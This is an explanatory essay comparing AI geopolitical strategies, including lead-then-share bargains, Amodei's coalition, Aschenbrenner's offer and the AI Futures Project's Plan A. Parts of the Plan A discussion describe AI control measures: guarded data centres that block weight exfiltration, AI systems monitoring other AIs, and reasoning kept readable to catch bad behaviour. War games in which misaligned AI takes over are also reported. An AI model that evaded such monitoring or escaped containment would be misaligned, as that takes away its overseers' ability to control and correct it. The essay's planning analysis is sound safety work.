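# Lead-then-share strategies: using an AI lead to reach a settlement

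## What a lead-then-share strategy is

A lead-then-share strategy is a plan for managing the arrival of very advanced AI. One state, alliance or company first gets well ahead of its rivals, then offers them some of the benefits of its lead in exchange for their agreement to limits. In most versions, the United States and its allies lead, and China is the rival whose agreement they need.

Suppose a US-led coalition has AI systems a year ahead of China's and offers China a deal. Chinese firms and hospitals may use the coalition's best systems over a connection the coalition runs and monitors, and China receives a fixed share of the revenue those systems earn. In return, China stops training models above a certain size and lets inspectors into its large data centres to verify this. If China accepts and both sides keep their word, China gets much of what it would have raced for, and the coalition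 no longer has to rush to build its next system.

China Books Review's *Before parity* proposed a much smaller trade of this kind in the spring of 2026. Anthropic, one of the leading US AI companies, had just built Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company let only a select group of institutions use it. Under the proposal, Washington would offer to have some important Chinese firms' code checked in exchange for Chinese restraint. Anthropic's engineers would run the tests, under a cap on usage. The commentary treats the American advantage as probably temporary and recommends that Washington shape the norms before China catches up.

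The two governments are a long way from a settlement, meaning a lasting arrangement on who may build advanced AI, under what limits, and who gets the benefits. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how that will work. A settlement would limit which models a country may build, and neither agreement does.

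### How far ahead is ahead

A lead is how far one actor's AI is ahead of the next actor's. People measure it in months, in compute (the chips and computing power that developers use to train and run AI models) or in what the systems can do, and these measures can give very different results. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that US models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The gap looks far wider when measured in chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis in which Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, produces 4% as much computing power in 2026 as its American counterpart Nvidia. So anyone who calls for "a one-year lead" should say which measure they mean.

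The same lead in months can also mean a larger gap in capability if progress speeds up. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) describes a school of thought in which AI systems soon do most AI research, so progress compounds and the leader pulls further ahead each month. If that is right, a six-month lead could one day be the difference between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence, meaning AI that far outdoes people at almost everything.

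The far end of this scale is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that no other actor or coalition could stop its holder from doing as it wishes. Amadori and colleagues describe it as military and economic dominance over the rest of the world, and they discuss two ways people have imagined using it. The holder could shut down every other AI programme by force or the threat of force, or a coalition that is winning could press the others diplomatically to join a non-proliferation regime, which would limit the most dangerous systems to a few actors.

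Lead-then-share strategies belong with the diplomatic version. They need a lead big enough that the rival prefers the deal to continuing to compete, but that lead doesn't have to be a decisive advantage. A decisive advantage may even be a problem for the strategy, because its holder no longer needs anyone else's agreement.

### Four steps, each of which can fail

In a lead-then-share strategy, an actor gains a lead in AI, holds it, uses it to reach an agreement and then honours that agreement. Writers who favour the strategy tend to write mostly about gaining and holding the lead.

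Gaining the lead means getting far enough ahead to matter, which may be much further than the United States is now. Anthropic wants a gap of 12 to 24 months by 2028, largely through tighter export controls, which are government limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or models abroad. The attempt can fall short because China has plenty of energy and strong researchers, and a visible American push may convince Beijing to spend more.

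Holding the lead is hard because knowledge leaks. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google published it in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. Other leaks are less voluntary. Anthropic lists smuggled chips, Chinese use of data centres outside China, and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy its abilities. A frightened rival could also launch a preventive attack, using force or sabotage to stop the leader from becoming stronger.

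In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* (2024), Gwern asks advocates of racing what they would do with a lead: "Then what?" A country that reaches human-level AI a year before China could spend that year hacking Chinese AI programmes, or lobby the United Nations to ban them and approve air strikes. It could share or license the technology to buy China off, or enjoy fast growth until the Chinese systems arrive. Gwern complains that people who want to win rarely say which of these they have in mind, or why a government would really do it. The complaint is fair, because a lead by itself produces no agreement, and the easy course for a government that is ahead is to stay ahead and decide later.

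*Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh's guest essay for the AI Futures Project (a research group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development), reduces the leader's choices to three. The leader can race on to superintelligence and trust the result, sabotage the followers to gain time, or make a deal. Marsh thinks the first two are terrible because racing on probably ends with AI systems in control and sabotage could start a world war.

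A leader might still prefer to race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of how security features in AI chips could support treaties, looks at when a country that is well ahead would gain by joining one. Even with an 80% chance of winning the race, it may do better to join. In an invented example, the leader values an equal agreement at 1, victory at 1.5, and both losing the race and an AI catastrophe at 0. With no risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so the leader races. If the race carries more than a one-in-six chance of catastrophe, its value drops below 1 and the leader should sign. If the leader still refuses, the follower can offer terms that favour the leader.

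In 2024, the United States turned down something close to a small lead-then-share bargain. US and Chinese officials met in Geneva that year for their first official talks on AI. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) commentary recounts this and argues that Washington should turn down any "chips for safety" deal in 2026, as it did in 2024. Such a deal would ease the controls on advanced chips in return for Chinese safety commitments.

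The agreement faces what political scientists call the commitment problem. A leader that promises to share later may by then be strong enough to gain by breaking the promise. The follower can foresee this, and so may reject a bargain that would have benefited both sides. The follower could also cheat, by using its access to distil the leader's models and then carrying on developing AI in secret.

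### Two uses for the same months

A lead can give its holder time or bargaining strength, and people who say a lead is good for safety often don't specify which they mean.

The safety margin is the time a leader can spend on safety work before the follower catches up. Marsh describes a plan called "burn the lead", in which the US government builds up a lead of at least a year and then spends it on alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, with AI systems doing much of that research. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) puts the time available at one to three years if the US government secures it, and at two to nine months if a leading company has only its own head start. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *Situational Awareness* of "cashing in" part of a lead, perhaps by delaying for six months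 at a critical moment. Deliberately slowing frontier development in this way, alone or by agreement, is called pacing.

Bargaining strength depends on what each side can expect if talks fail. A bigger American lead makes the no-deal outcome better for the United States and worse for China, so China has more reason to settle. This doesn't require anyone to slow down, and slowing down would undermine it.

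A plan that counts the same months of lead as both safety margin and leverage counts them twice. If the coalition that is twelve months ahead stops training new models for eight months to do safety work, while China continues at its old pace, it will have safer systems but only a four-month lead to negotiate with. If it keeps all twelve months for the negotiation, it will have more leverage but the safety work will be undone. Some safety research takes only a share of the compute and doesn't require a pause, and a deal that binds China to slow down would create time for the rest. The prospect of such a deal is a reason to bargain before using up the lead, but it depends on the talks succeeding.

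A larger lead does not always make a deal more likely. Marsh worries that it also makes racing more attractive to the United States. American strength may persuade China to negotiate if China is the reluctant party. But if both sides already lean towards a deal, making the race safer for one of them can shrink the set of terms that both would accept. In the invented example above, if the leader's safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe from one in four to one in ten, a country that would have signed now prefers to race. Marsh is unsure which effect is stronger, and so is cautious about policies meant mainly to widen the lead.

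### Sharing benefits and sharing power

A leader can share benefits or power. Benefit-sharing gives others gains from AI without much changing the balance of power. For example, a coalition might let foreign hospitals use a diagnostic model over a connection it can cut off. Power-sharing gives others technology or decision rights that shift the balance, such as a veto over what the leader may deploy, or the weights of a frontier model (the numbers that make up the trained system, which let anyone with enough chips run and modify it).

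Money is hard to classify as either a benefit or power. A yearly payment that the leader can stop looks like a benefit. A very large, irrevocable payment looks more like power, because the recipient can spend it on chips, factories or missiles, and stays richer whatever the leader does next. The difference matters because of the commitment problem. Gifts the leader can revoke are the safest to give, but a rival has good reason to discount them. An irrevocable gift is more credible, but it also strengthens the rival more.

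How much the leader must offer a country depends on how much it asks that country to give up. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, suggests that sharing AI resources could persuade states that are not at the frontier to join. A country with no frontier programme gives up little by signing, but China would give up a great deal and might well want power in return, or at least something it could keep if the United States withdrew.

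The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the plan gives China access to algorithms, time for its firms to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. The terms most likely to attract Beijing are thus the ones Washington is least likely to accept. Washington would more readily accept a deal that kept a decisive American advantage, but to Beijing that would look like containment.

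### Neighbouring ideas, and where people disagree

Two other strategies resemble a lead-then-share strategy. In the first, a state tries to win and keep everything, using a decisive advantage to impose its will. For years this would involve the same chip controls and data centres as a lead-then-share strategy, so a rival could not tell the two apart. In the second, a state shares with little or no lead, either by releasing its models openly or by bargaining with a near equal. It can still get an agreement, but it has little to offer that the other side couldn't soon build for itself.

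People who take the strategy seriously fall roughly into three camps. Aschenbrenner, Anthropic and its chief executive Dario Amodei want democracies to lead first and then offer terms, though they differ on how much to share. Marsh and the AI Futures Project would rather reach an agreement early, and others want the rival powers to build advanced AI jointly. Critics see the strategy as a bid for hegemony, in which the strong impose terms and call it "sharing".

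Some of the camps' disagreements are factual, or could become so: how large a lead must be and how long it lasts, whether seeking it makes the race more dangerous, and whether a rival would strike before the lead became decisive. The camps disagree about the bargain itself, both on what a leader could offer that China would want and on whether China could believe the promise. They also differ on timing. Waiting might give the United States a stronger bargaining position, but Marsh expects it to make any deal harder to verify, because China will be making more of its own chips and there will be far more compute in the world to track.

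## The case for leading first and then offering terms

Dario Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner set out the strategy most fully, in separate essays from 2024. Both argue that democracies should get well ahead in AI before bargaining with China. They differ on what the bargain would be, and neither discusses it at length.

### Amodei's coalition

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, is more hopeful about what AI could do for health, poverty and work than about its effects on war and government. Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, because it makes propaganda and surveillance much easier. So he wants democracies to have the advantage when "powerful AI" arrives, by which he means something like a country of geniuses in a data centre.

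In his plan, a coalition of democracies begins by securing its own supply of chips, scaling up its AI quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. This gives the coalition a clear but perhaps temporary advantage, which it uses to build military superiority. It also offers the benefits of AI to more and more countries, on condition that they support its efforts to promote democracy.

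Each country that accepts makes it harder for the others to stay out. If Brazil and Indonesia joined to get better medicines and faster growth, for example, China would lose two large markets for its own AI and perhaps some diplomatic support. Amodei expects that the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually be better off taking the same bargain, giving up the competition to get the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger opponent. He calls this his "current guess" at the best approach, and thinks it would require extraordinarily wise decisions about how to balance threats and rewards.

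Amodei calls the plan the "entente strategy". He explains in a footnote that "entente" is the title of a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American policy research organisation, which lays out roughly the same strategy. RAND does not seem to have published a paper under that title since. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who thinks the plan amounts to a "suicide race", credits the term to both Amodei and RAND in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). Two RAND researchers have since recommended something quite different. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at nearly all mental work), whatever course the race takes, and state that theirs is not a strategy for winning it.

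The 2024 plan would require a lot of China. Amodei hopes that democracies can turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, which he calls an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He also wants them to use their better AI to get uncensored information to people in autocracies. He imagines everyone carrying an AI adviser on peaceful resistance that no dictator could block. A Chinese leader would have to weigh all this against the benefits of the coalition's offer.

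### What Amodei's 2026 essays change

In 2024 Amodei argued for the coalition mainly on grounds of power and human rights. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he adds an argument from safety. He thinks stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially, is impossible because authoritarian countries would carry on even if all the companies in democratic countries agreed to stop. He sees no way to persuade those countries otherwise or to enforce a deal.

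Amodei does think democracies could use their lead to slow down slightly. They would refuse to sell China chips and the equipment to make them, which would hold China back for a few years. They would then use some of that time to build powerful AI more carefully, and still finish comfortably ahead. This uses the lead as a safety margin and doesn't require China to agree to anything, but it works only once. Amodei doubts that chip controls can delay China by more than a few years, because it will eventually make its own chips, but he expects the critical period to fall within those years.

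He also compares AI-armed democracies to an immune system, which people need but which can attack the body. He argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and he wants an international taboo against the worst abuses. These limits give some reason to trust the coalition with so much power, but they would depend on the same governments that hold it.

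In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei describes membership in the coalition in much more detail. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules and defend each other against hostile AI. They would also align their drug approval systems so that drugs developed with AI reach patients sooner, and help each other through any employment crisis AI causes.

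Some of this is benefit-sharing, but handing over chips and chipmaking equipment is power-sharing. An ally would therefore get considerably more than the "benefits" of the 2024 plan. China would get neither unless it joined, and the conditions are strict. Members must reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei proposes for the United States, including a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home. Amodei promises that each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. But the Chinese government already uses AI for surveillance, including in its repression of the Uyghurs, so it would have to change how it governs as well as how it builds AI.

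The plan's intended outcome has also changed. The 2024 version ended with even the worst adversaries accepting the bargain. In June 2026 Amodei still wanted the whole world to join, but he argued that the coalition was worth building even if it didn't, because it would put democracies in the best position to contain and outcompete the regimes that stayed repressive. Under this version, a settlement with China would be welcome but not necessary.

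### Aschenbrenner's offer to a beaten rival

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, four months before Amodei's first essay. He gives more attention than Amodei does to why the two sides can't simply sign a treaty at the start. He argues that by the time both governments take AI seriously enough to worry about its dangers, they will also realise that it could decide which of them dominates the world, so each will be tempted to cheat and will expect the other to do the same.

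Aschenbrenner compares this to nuclear arms control. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their arsenals, but each kept thousands of warheads. If one side had secretly built a few hundred more, the other could still have retaliated, so cheating would have gained little. A world with no nuclear weapons would be far less stable, because the first country to rebuild a handful could threaten everyone else. He thinks an AI treaty between close rivals would be similarly unstable, because if a few months' lead is decisive, a secret project lasting a few months would be enough to win.

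The argument is strong if progress is that fast and cheating is that easy to hide, but both conditions could fail. If a treaty stopped AI development well before AI systems could rapidly improve themselves, a cheater would have much further to go and inspectors would have more time to notice. The very large data centres a cheater would need might also be hard to hide.

Aschenbrenner's case for a lead is mostly about safety. He thinks that with a two-month lead, the United States would have no margin and would rush from roughly human-level AI to systems vastly smarter than people, for fear that China was about to do the same. With a two-year lead, it could slow down at the most dangerous stage and put more of its compute into alignment.

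He also believes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence would be decisive in war. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with far better technology destroyed much of the Iraqi army in a hundred-hour ground campaign. The coalition had 292 dead and Iraq at least 20,000. He thinks such a lead might even allow a country to disable an adversary's nuclear weapons. So the two years he wants for safety would probably also give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, even if it hadn't sought one.

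Once it is clear that the United States will win, Aschenbrenner would offer China and other adversaries a deal. The United States would guarantee not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety norms and a non-proliferation regime. China would agree because it would have no better option. The United States would make the offer partly to avoid a tense standoff or a last attempt by China to sabotage the American programme.

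The Chinese Communist Party would probably find Aschenbrenner's terms much easier to accept than Amodei's. Aschenbrenner offers to leave the Party alone, while Amodei wants to promote democracy and sets conditions on how members treat their own citizens. But Aschenbrenner's guarantee has a severe commitment problem, because it would come from a country that could soon overpower China.

The offer is also hard to time. China may still think it can win if the offer comes too early, and may already have attacked if it comes too late. Aschenbrenner himself expects strong incentives to disable a rival's data centres before its lead becomes irreversible. He says the offer should come when the outcome is clear, but it may not become clear to both governments at the same time. American officials would know what their best unreleased systems could do, while Chinese officials would have to guess or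 take the Americans' word for it.

Both men cite the nuclear age as a precedent. Amodei likens his coalition to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that helped other countries with civilian nuclear technology on condition that they didn't use it for weapons. Aschenbrenner says that offering peaceful technology in exchange for non-proliferation, backed by American military power, is the only path shown to work. The precedent fits countries such as Brazil or Indonesia, which have little of a programme to give up. It fits China poorly, because China's position is closer to that of the Soviet Union, which never traded its bombs for reactors and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 as one of the powers allowed to keep nuclear weapons.

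### Anthropic's 2028 goal

In May 2026 Anthropic proposed a plan for Washington based on this idea. It wants the United States to have a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. If American companies released a model with a major new ability that year, China would have nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic argues that this would give democracies time to set the rules.

To get there, Anthropic wants the American government to spend more on enforcing chip controls and to close the gaps in them. One gap is that American law restricts the sale of chips but not their remote use, so Chinese companies can train models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. Anthropic also suggests a law clarifying that distillation attacks are illegal, and measures to help American companies share information about these attacks. It also wants the government to promote American AI abroad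 so that other countries don't come to depend on Chinese systems.

Aschenbrenner would put more effort into security at the AI companies than into export controls. In 2024 he thought China could probably make or buy enough chips to compete, and that the American advantage lay mainly in algorithms, which Chinese spies could easily steal. Anthropic thinks compute matters most, because companies with more of it can run more experiments and so find better algorithms too. If Anthropic is right, export controls can largely preserve the American lead, but if Aschenbrenner is right, one well-placed spy could cancel their effect.

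Anthropic calls a lead a "fundamental prerequisite" for democracies to get favourable terms from authoritarian states. It also says that safety talks with China have the best prospects when the United States is far ahead, because in a close race companies rush out new models and governments hesitate to regulate. It further supports this claim with evidence that Chinese companies take fewer precautions. Only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a US government test that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

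These figures are a reason to worry about Chinese AI, but they don't show that China would negotiate more seriously if it fell further behind. It might instead put everything into catching up. In Geneva in 2024, when the United States already had a lead, the Chinese delegation mostly wanted to discuss lifting the export controls.

Anthropic says little about what it would share. In its favourable scenario, the United States has leverage over China on AI governance, trade and strategic competition, but Anthropic names nothing that China would receive for cooperating. Other countries benefit mainly as customers for American AI, while Chinese AI companies can sell only to a small group of autocracies. It isn't obvious why China would prefer this to continued competition.

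Anthropic also rejects the idea that the race has a finish line, and describes a continuing contest for advantage. That may well be more realistic than Aschenbrenner's decisive win, but he at least specifies when the United States should make its offer. In a contest that never ends, the United States would always have a reason to wait for a slightly better position. Anthropic has a commercial interest too, since it competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict.

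### When the leader is a company

A company could try something similar on a smaller scale. The leading laboratory would use its head start to slow down when its systems became dangerous, or to set safety norms that the others followed. It wouldn't need a treaty or even a law. But it would have little time, perhaps two to nine months by Greenblatt's estimate, and its closest rivals might be in the same city.

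Amodei doesn't think a company can do this alone. If one company holds back, he writes, others will build the technology nearly as fast. He wants regulation and industry standards to govern the race among companies in democracies, while chip controls hold China back. Both are needed because rules alone would slow American companies and shrink the lead over China, while chip controls alone would give American companies extra time that they would use up competing with one another.

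Anthropic has tried to set norms largely through legislation. It supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make AI developers disclose their safety procedures. In June 2026 it also proposed compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block dangerous ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. A leader that writes the norms does have an obvious temptation to write ones that it already meets and its smaller competitors can't afford.

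In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The Charter suggested a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years as a typical trigger. Under this clause the follower gives way, whereas in a lead-then-share strategy the leader makes the offer. The purpose is similar, though, because a leader with no close rival has time to be careful. The clause's weakness is that OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is close enough and safe enough to deserve its help. As of December 2026, OpenAI still competes with Anthropic and Google at the frontier, and the clause has had no visible effect on the race.

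Companies also can't promise much to other countries, because their own government can overrule them. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts that the US Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on 12 June 2026, just after Amodei had called for a coalition that shares AI's benefits. Access was restored on 1 July, according to Lawfare. Until then, an ally that had built its hospitals' software on those models would have been cut off from them, whatever the company had promised.

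### The argument, premise by premise

These proposals differ in detail but share most of their reasoning, starting with the belief that advanced AI will soon matter enormously to military and economic power. Amodei suggests that a country three years behind could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. If AI turns out to be a more ordinary technology, a lead in it won't be worth much and rivals will have little reason to settle. Even if the belief is right, the strategy also depends on several other assumptions.

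| What has to be true | The question that tests it |
|---|---|
| A deal between near-equals would fail, or would be worse than a later one. | Could rivals agree first or build AI jointly, and is it better to bargain now or later? |
| The leader can get far enough ahead and stay there long enough. | How large must a lead be, and how long does it last? |
| Trying to get ahead removes more danger than it adds. | Does seeking a lead make the race more dangerous? |
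| The rival doesn't attack while it still has the chance. | Would rivals strike before the lead is decisive? |
| The leader can offer something the rival wants more than a chance to catch up. | What could an AI leader offer? |
| The leader makes the offer and honours it, and the rival believes that it will. | Why is a promise to share hard to believe, and what could make it binding? |
| Other countries will accept the leader's right to set the terms. | Is the strategy a bid for hegemony? |

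Someone who wants a lead only as a safety margin, as Amodei roughly does in *The Adolescence of Technology*, needs the United States to get ahead without provoking an attack or a more reckless race, but doesn't need most of the other premises in the table to hold. Using the lead to reach a settlement requires nearly all of them. If each of the seven premises had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all held would be about 21%. They aren't really independent, and an early agreement depends on uncertain premises of its own, so a low figure doesn't show that bargaining now is better. But it does suggest that people should be less confident in the whole plan than in any one part of it.

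Some of the premises also conflict. The two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wants for safety would give China more reason to attack early and less reason to trust any promise that follows. A lead of a few months would make American promises easier to believe, but it would leave the United States less time for safety and less to bargain with. A lead of intermediate length might avoid both sets of problems, but none of these proposals shows that it would.

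The least defended premise is that the leader would make a generous offer. Aschenbrenner's main reason is that the United States would want to avoid a desperate Chinese attack, but that reason would weaken as American defences improved. Amodei relies on the wisdom of the coalition's leaders, and Anthropic doesn't say what the offer would be. An American president with a two-year lead would face pressure from the armed forces and AI companies to keep that lead, and would have to persuade Congress to share the gains with a country that had just lost.

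## The case for agreeing first or building jointly

Aschenbrenner expects an early treaty to fail because a secret project lasting a few months could win the race. Some writers have tried to design an agreement in which cheating would take too long to be worthwhile. Others propose that several countries build advanced AI together, so that no winner has to decide afterwards what to share.

### Plan A's bargain

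The most detailed proposal for agreeing first is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story in which the American government makes good decisions and everyone else pursues their own interests. The project recommends this course but doesn't predict it. In the story, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

The two governments agree to ban "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, describes the principles behind the deal in an interview recorded later that month, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The main principle is to buy time. Companies keep improving their AI, but at about the pace of the past couple of decades. They also publish almost everything about how they train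 it, including the activity logs of their training data centres. Customers' conversations stay private, and the companies keep the models' weights secret so that terrorists can't remove the safeguards.

With no intelligence explosions and few research secrets, companies in many countries can catch up with the leaders. Kokotajlo wants this because he fears a monopoly on AI. He also wants progress to be reversible, so that if the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing power the other has built since signing. Either each side holds kill switches for the other's new data centres, or those data centres stand in third countries.

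Unlike the leader in a lead-then-share strategy, the United States shares its best algorithms at the start, and China accepts limits and inspections at the same time.

### How the two sides would check on each other

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the inspection system in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and few factories can make them. The two governments would send inspectors to those factories and allow sales only to licensed buyers. Most existing chips are in data centres that are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as whole power plants produce. Officials would trace the rest through sales records. All the chips would then go to data centres where the other side's auditors could see what ran on them.

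The AI Futures Project thinks this would account for about 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a country that hid the other 1.5%, and used it as dangerously as possible, would need more than ten years to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Plan A's answer to Aschenbrenner is that a few months of cheating wouldn't win the race for a project with about a hundredth of the world's compute.

Someone who doubts the calculation might think a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years. Kokotajlo replies that if so, the legal projects, which have nearly all the compute, could get there within months. So anyone who thinks a treaty would be easy to cheat on should also be more afraid of the race. He is right, but this doesn't make the treaty any safer. If superintelligence needs little compute, racing and agreeing are both very dangerous.

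Publishing research also helps cheats. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, estimates that a hidden project could use 38% of the progress that the legal projects make. Strict secrecy would cut that to 7%, but the wider world would then learn almost nothing about whether the systems were safe, whereas full publication would give it about 90% of the information that matters for safety decisions. The same author estimates a risk of around 20% that a hidden project overtakes the legal ones or comes close enough to force them to respond.

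In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued for restricting the publication of new AI research, because someone might discover a method that needs only modest hardware. The reader proposed that Chinese officials work inside American laboratories and Americans inside Chinese ones. Another reader pointed out that both governments would then know about any such method, and either could use it in secret. Kokotajlo is open to tighter restrictions but worries that they would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

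### The timetable

In the story, AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 presidential election, and the deal takes effect in 2029. AI development first halts for about six months while engineers install monitoring equipment. In the early 2030s the two governments cap AI capabilities and raise the cap together. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI systems match the best human experts in nearly every profession.

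Vast numbers of these systems then work on alignment. People don't have to trust them completely, because they run in guarded data centres with such slow outside connections that copying out their weights would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries also monitor them. In the scenario, the alignment work succeeds and superintelligence follows in 2040, but the pause could continue if the work failed.

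*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the length of a pause matters less than how people use it. If AI progress had stopped before the transformer was invented, for example, researchers would have spent years studying the wrong kind of system. A good five-year slowdown could be worth more than a poor ten-year one. The same applies to the safety margin that Aschenbrenner and Amodei hope to get from a lead, though that margin would be much shorter than the decade or so that Plan A is meant to provide.

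Change would still be very fast by ordinary standards under Plan A's slowdown. The world economy grows by about 85% a year in 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. The American government pays its citizens a dividend and later extends a smaller one to people abroad. Other countries that follow the rules get access to the AI systems, data centres on their territory and a share of the new wealth. But *Introducing Plan A* describes them as something between observers and voting members, with the United States and China making the main decisions.

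### Would they sign, and would it work?

Kokotajlo doubts that China would want the deal today. He thinks its leaders probably don't worry much about losing control of AI and believe that time is on their side. They might change their minds if they saw that the American advantage in chips would keep China behind until superintelligence arrived. So Plan A also relies on an American lead to get China to negotiate, but the United States trades that lead away before it becomes decisive.

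If one side refuses, Kokotajlo guesses it will be the United States, because a country that is ahead tends to think things are going well. His argument to American officials who care only about beating China is that they want to win partly because the United States is a democracy, and it might not stay one if a president or a chief executive commanded an army of superintelligent systems.

According to 80,000 Hours, Plan A's authors put the chance of it or something like it happening at 5–20%. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a 95% chance of a great future if people carry out the plan well for ten years, compared with 50% for a crude slowdown enforced by harsh limits on compute and 20% for no slowdown. But the 95% assumes the deal holds, and one author thinks there is about a 50% chance that it breaks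 down or seriously degrades within ten years.

The project has also run about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. In most of them the players race to superintelligence. Sometimes the American and Chinese players agree to shut everything down, but usually too late. The project has run about ten games in which the two countries have already agreed in principle to something like Plan A, and these go much better on average. These games don't test whether real governments would agree, because the organisers assume it, but they suggest that transparency matters. In one recent game, the players limited compute without letting outsiders see how companies used it. Alignment research made little progress, a new American administration removed the limits a few years later, and misaligned AI systems took over.

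### What the United States would give up

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* is a sympathetic critique from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. One of its concerns is that Plan A would strengthen China. The United States' share of the world's compute would fall from 80% at the start of the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%. Kokotajlo points out that the United States would keep its lead in compute throughout, but the lead would shrink from tenfold to less than twofold.

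If the deal then collapsed and nobody destroyed the new data centres, China would be in a much better position to win the race than it is today. Even if both sides destroyed them, China would keep the American algorithms and probably the latest chip technology. Forethought thinks a Chinese victory would probably lead to a single global dictator.

Kokotajlo thinks the algorithms are a smaller concession than they look, since Chinese intelligence has probably stolen most of them already. He also argues that the best way to slow China is to slow the United States, because so much Chinese progress comes from copying American companies. He would therefore change the plan so that the United States regulates its own companies first. They may now use about half of their compute for research and training. A rule could cut this to 20% and leave the rest for serving customers, which he guesses would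 slow progress by 25–50%. The United States would then ask China to do the same.

These replies are plausible for algorithms, although nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how much China has stolen. They don't help much with compute, where Anthropic thinks the American advantage mostly lies. Forethought thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is unlikely would have good reason to reject that tradeoff.

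### Compute that piles up during the slowdown

Forethought's main objection to Plan A is that it slows algorithmic progress while companies keep building data centres, so an intelligence explosion would be faster if the deal collapsed. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and about 100-fold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster and take about two weeks. In 2040 it would take less than a day.

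Unused algorithms would pile up too, because researchers could publish methods that the governments judged too dangerous to use. A cheat could then adopt all of them at once, and many more companies and countries would have enough compute to try.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. If an intelligence explosion was 99% likely to kill everyone anyway, speeding it up makes little difference. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented one, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, Plan A could create a new danger.

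To address this problem, the proposal would let each side destroy the other's new data centres. Forethought doubts that either government would attack, because it would lose its own data centres in return. Forethought leans towards the opposite policy, in which governments ban new chip factories and data centres and let algorithms improve slowly. If that deal collapsed, the competitors would have to build the extra compute before they could use it.

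Kokotajlo's side replies that nobody can uninvent an algorithm and that algorithms leak to hidden projects, while inspectors can count and guard chips. It also argues that new kinds of AI are more likely to break existing safety methods than extra copies of a familiar kind, and that plentiful compute makes it practical to use safer but less efficient methods. For example, today's models do much of their reasoning in text that people can read, which helps people catch bad behaviour. If a more efficient design hid that reasoning, companies with ten times as much compute could keep using the readable version.

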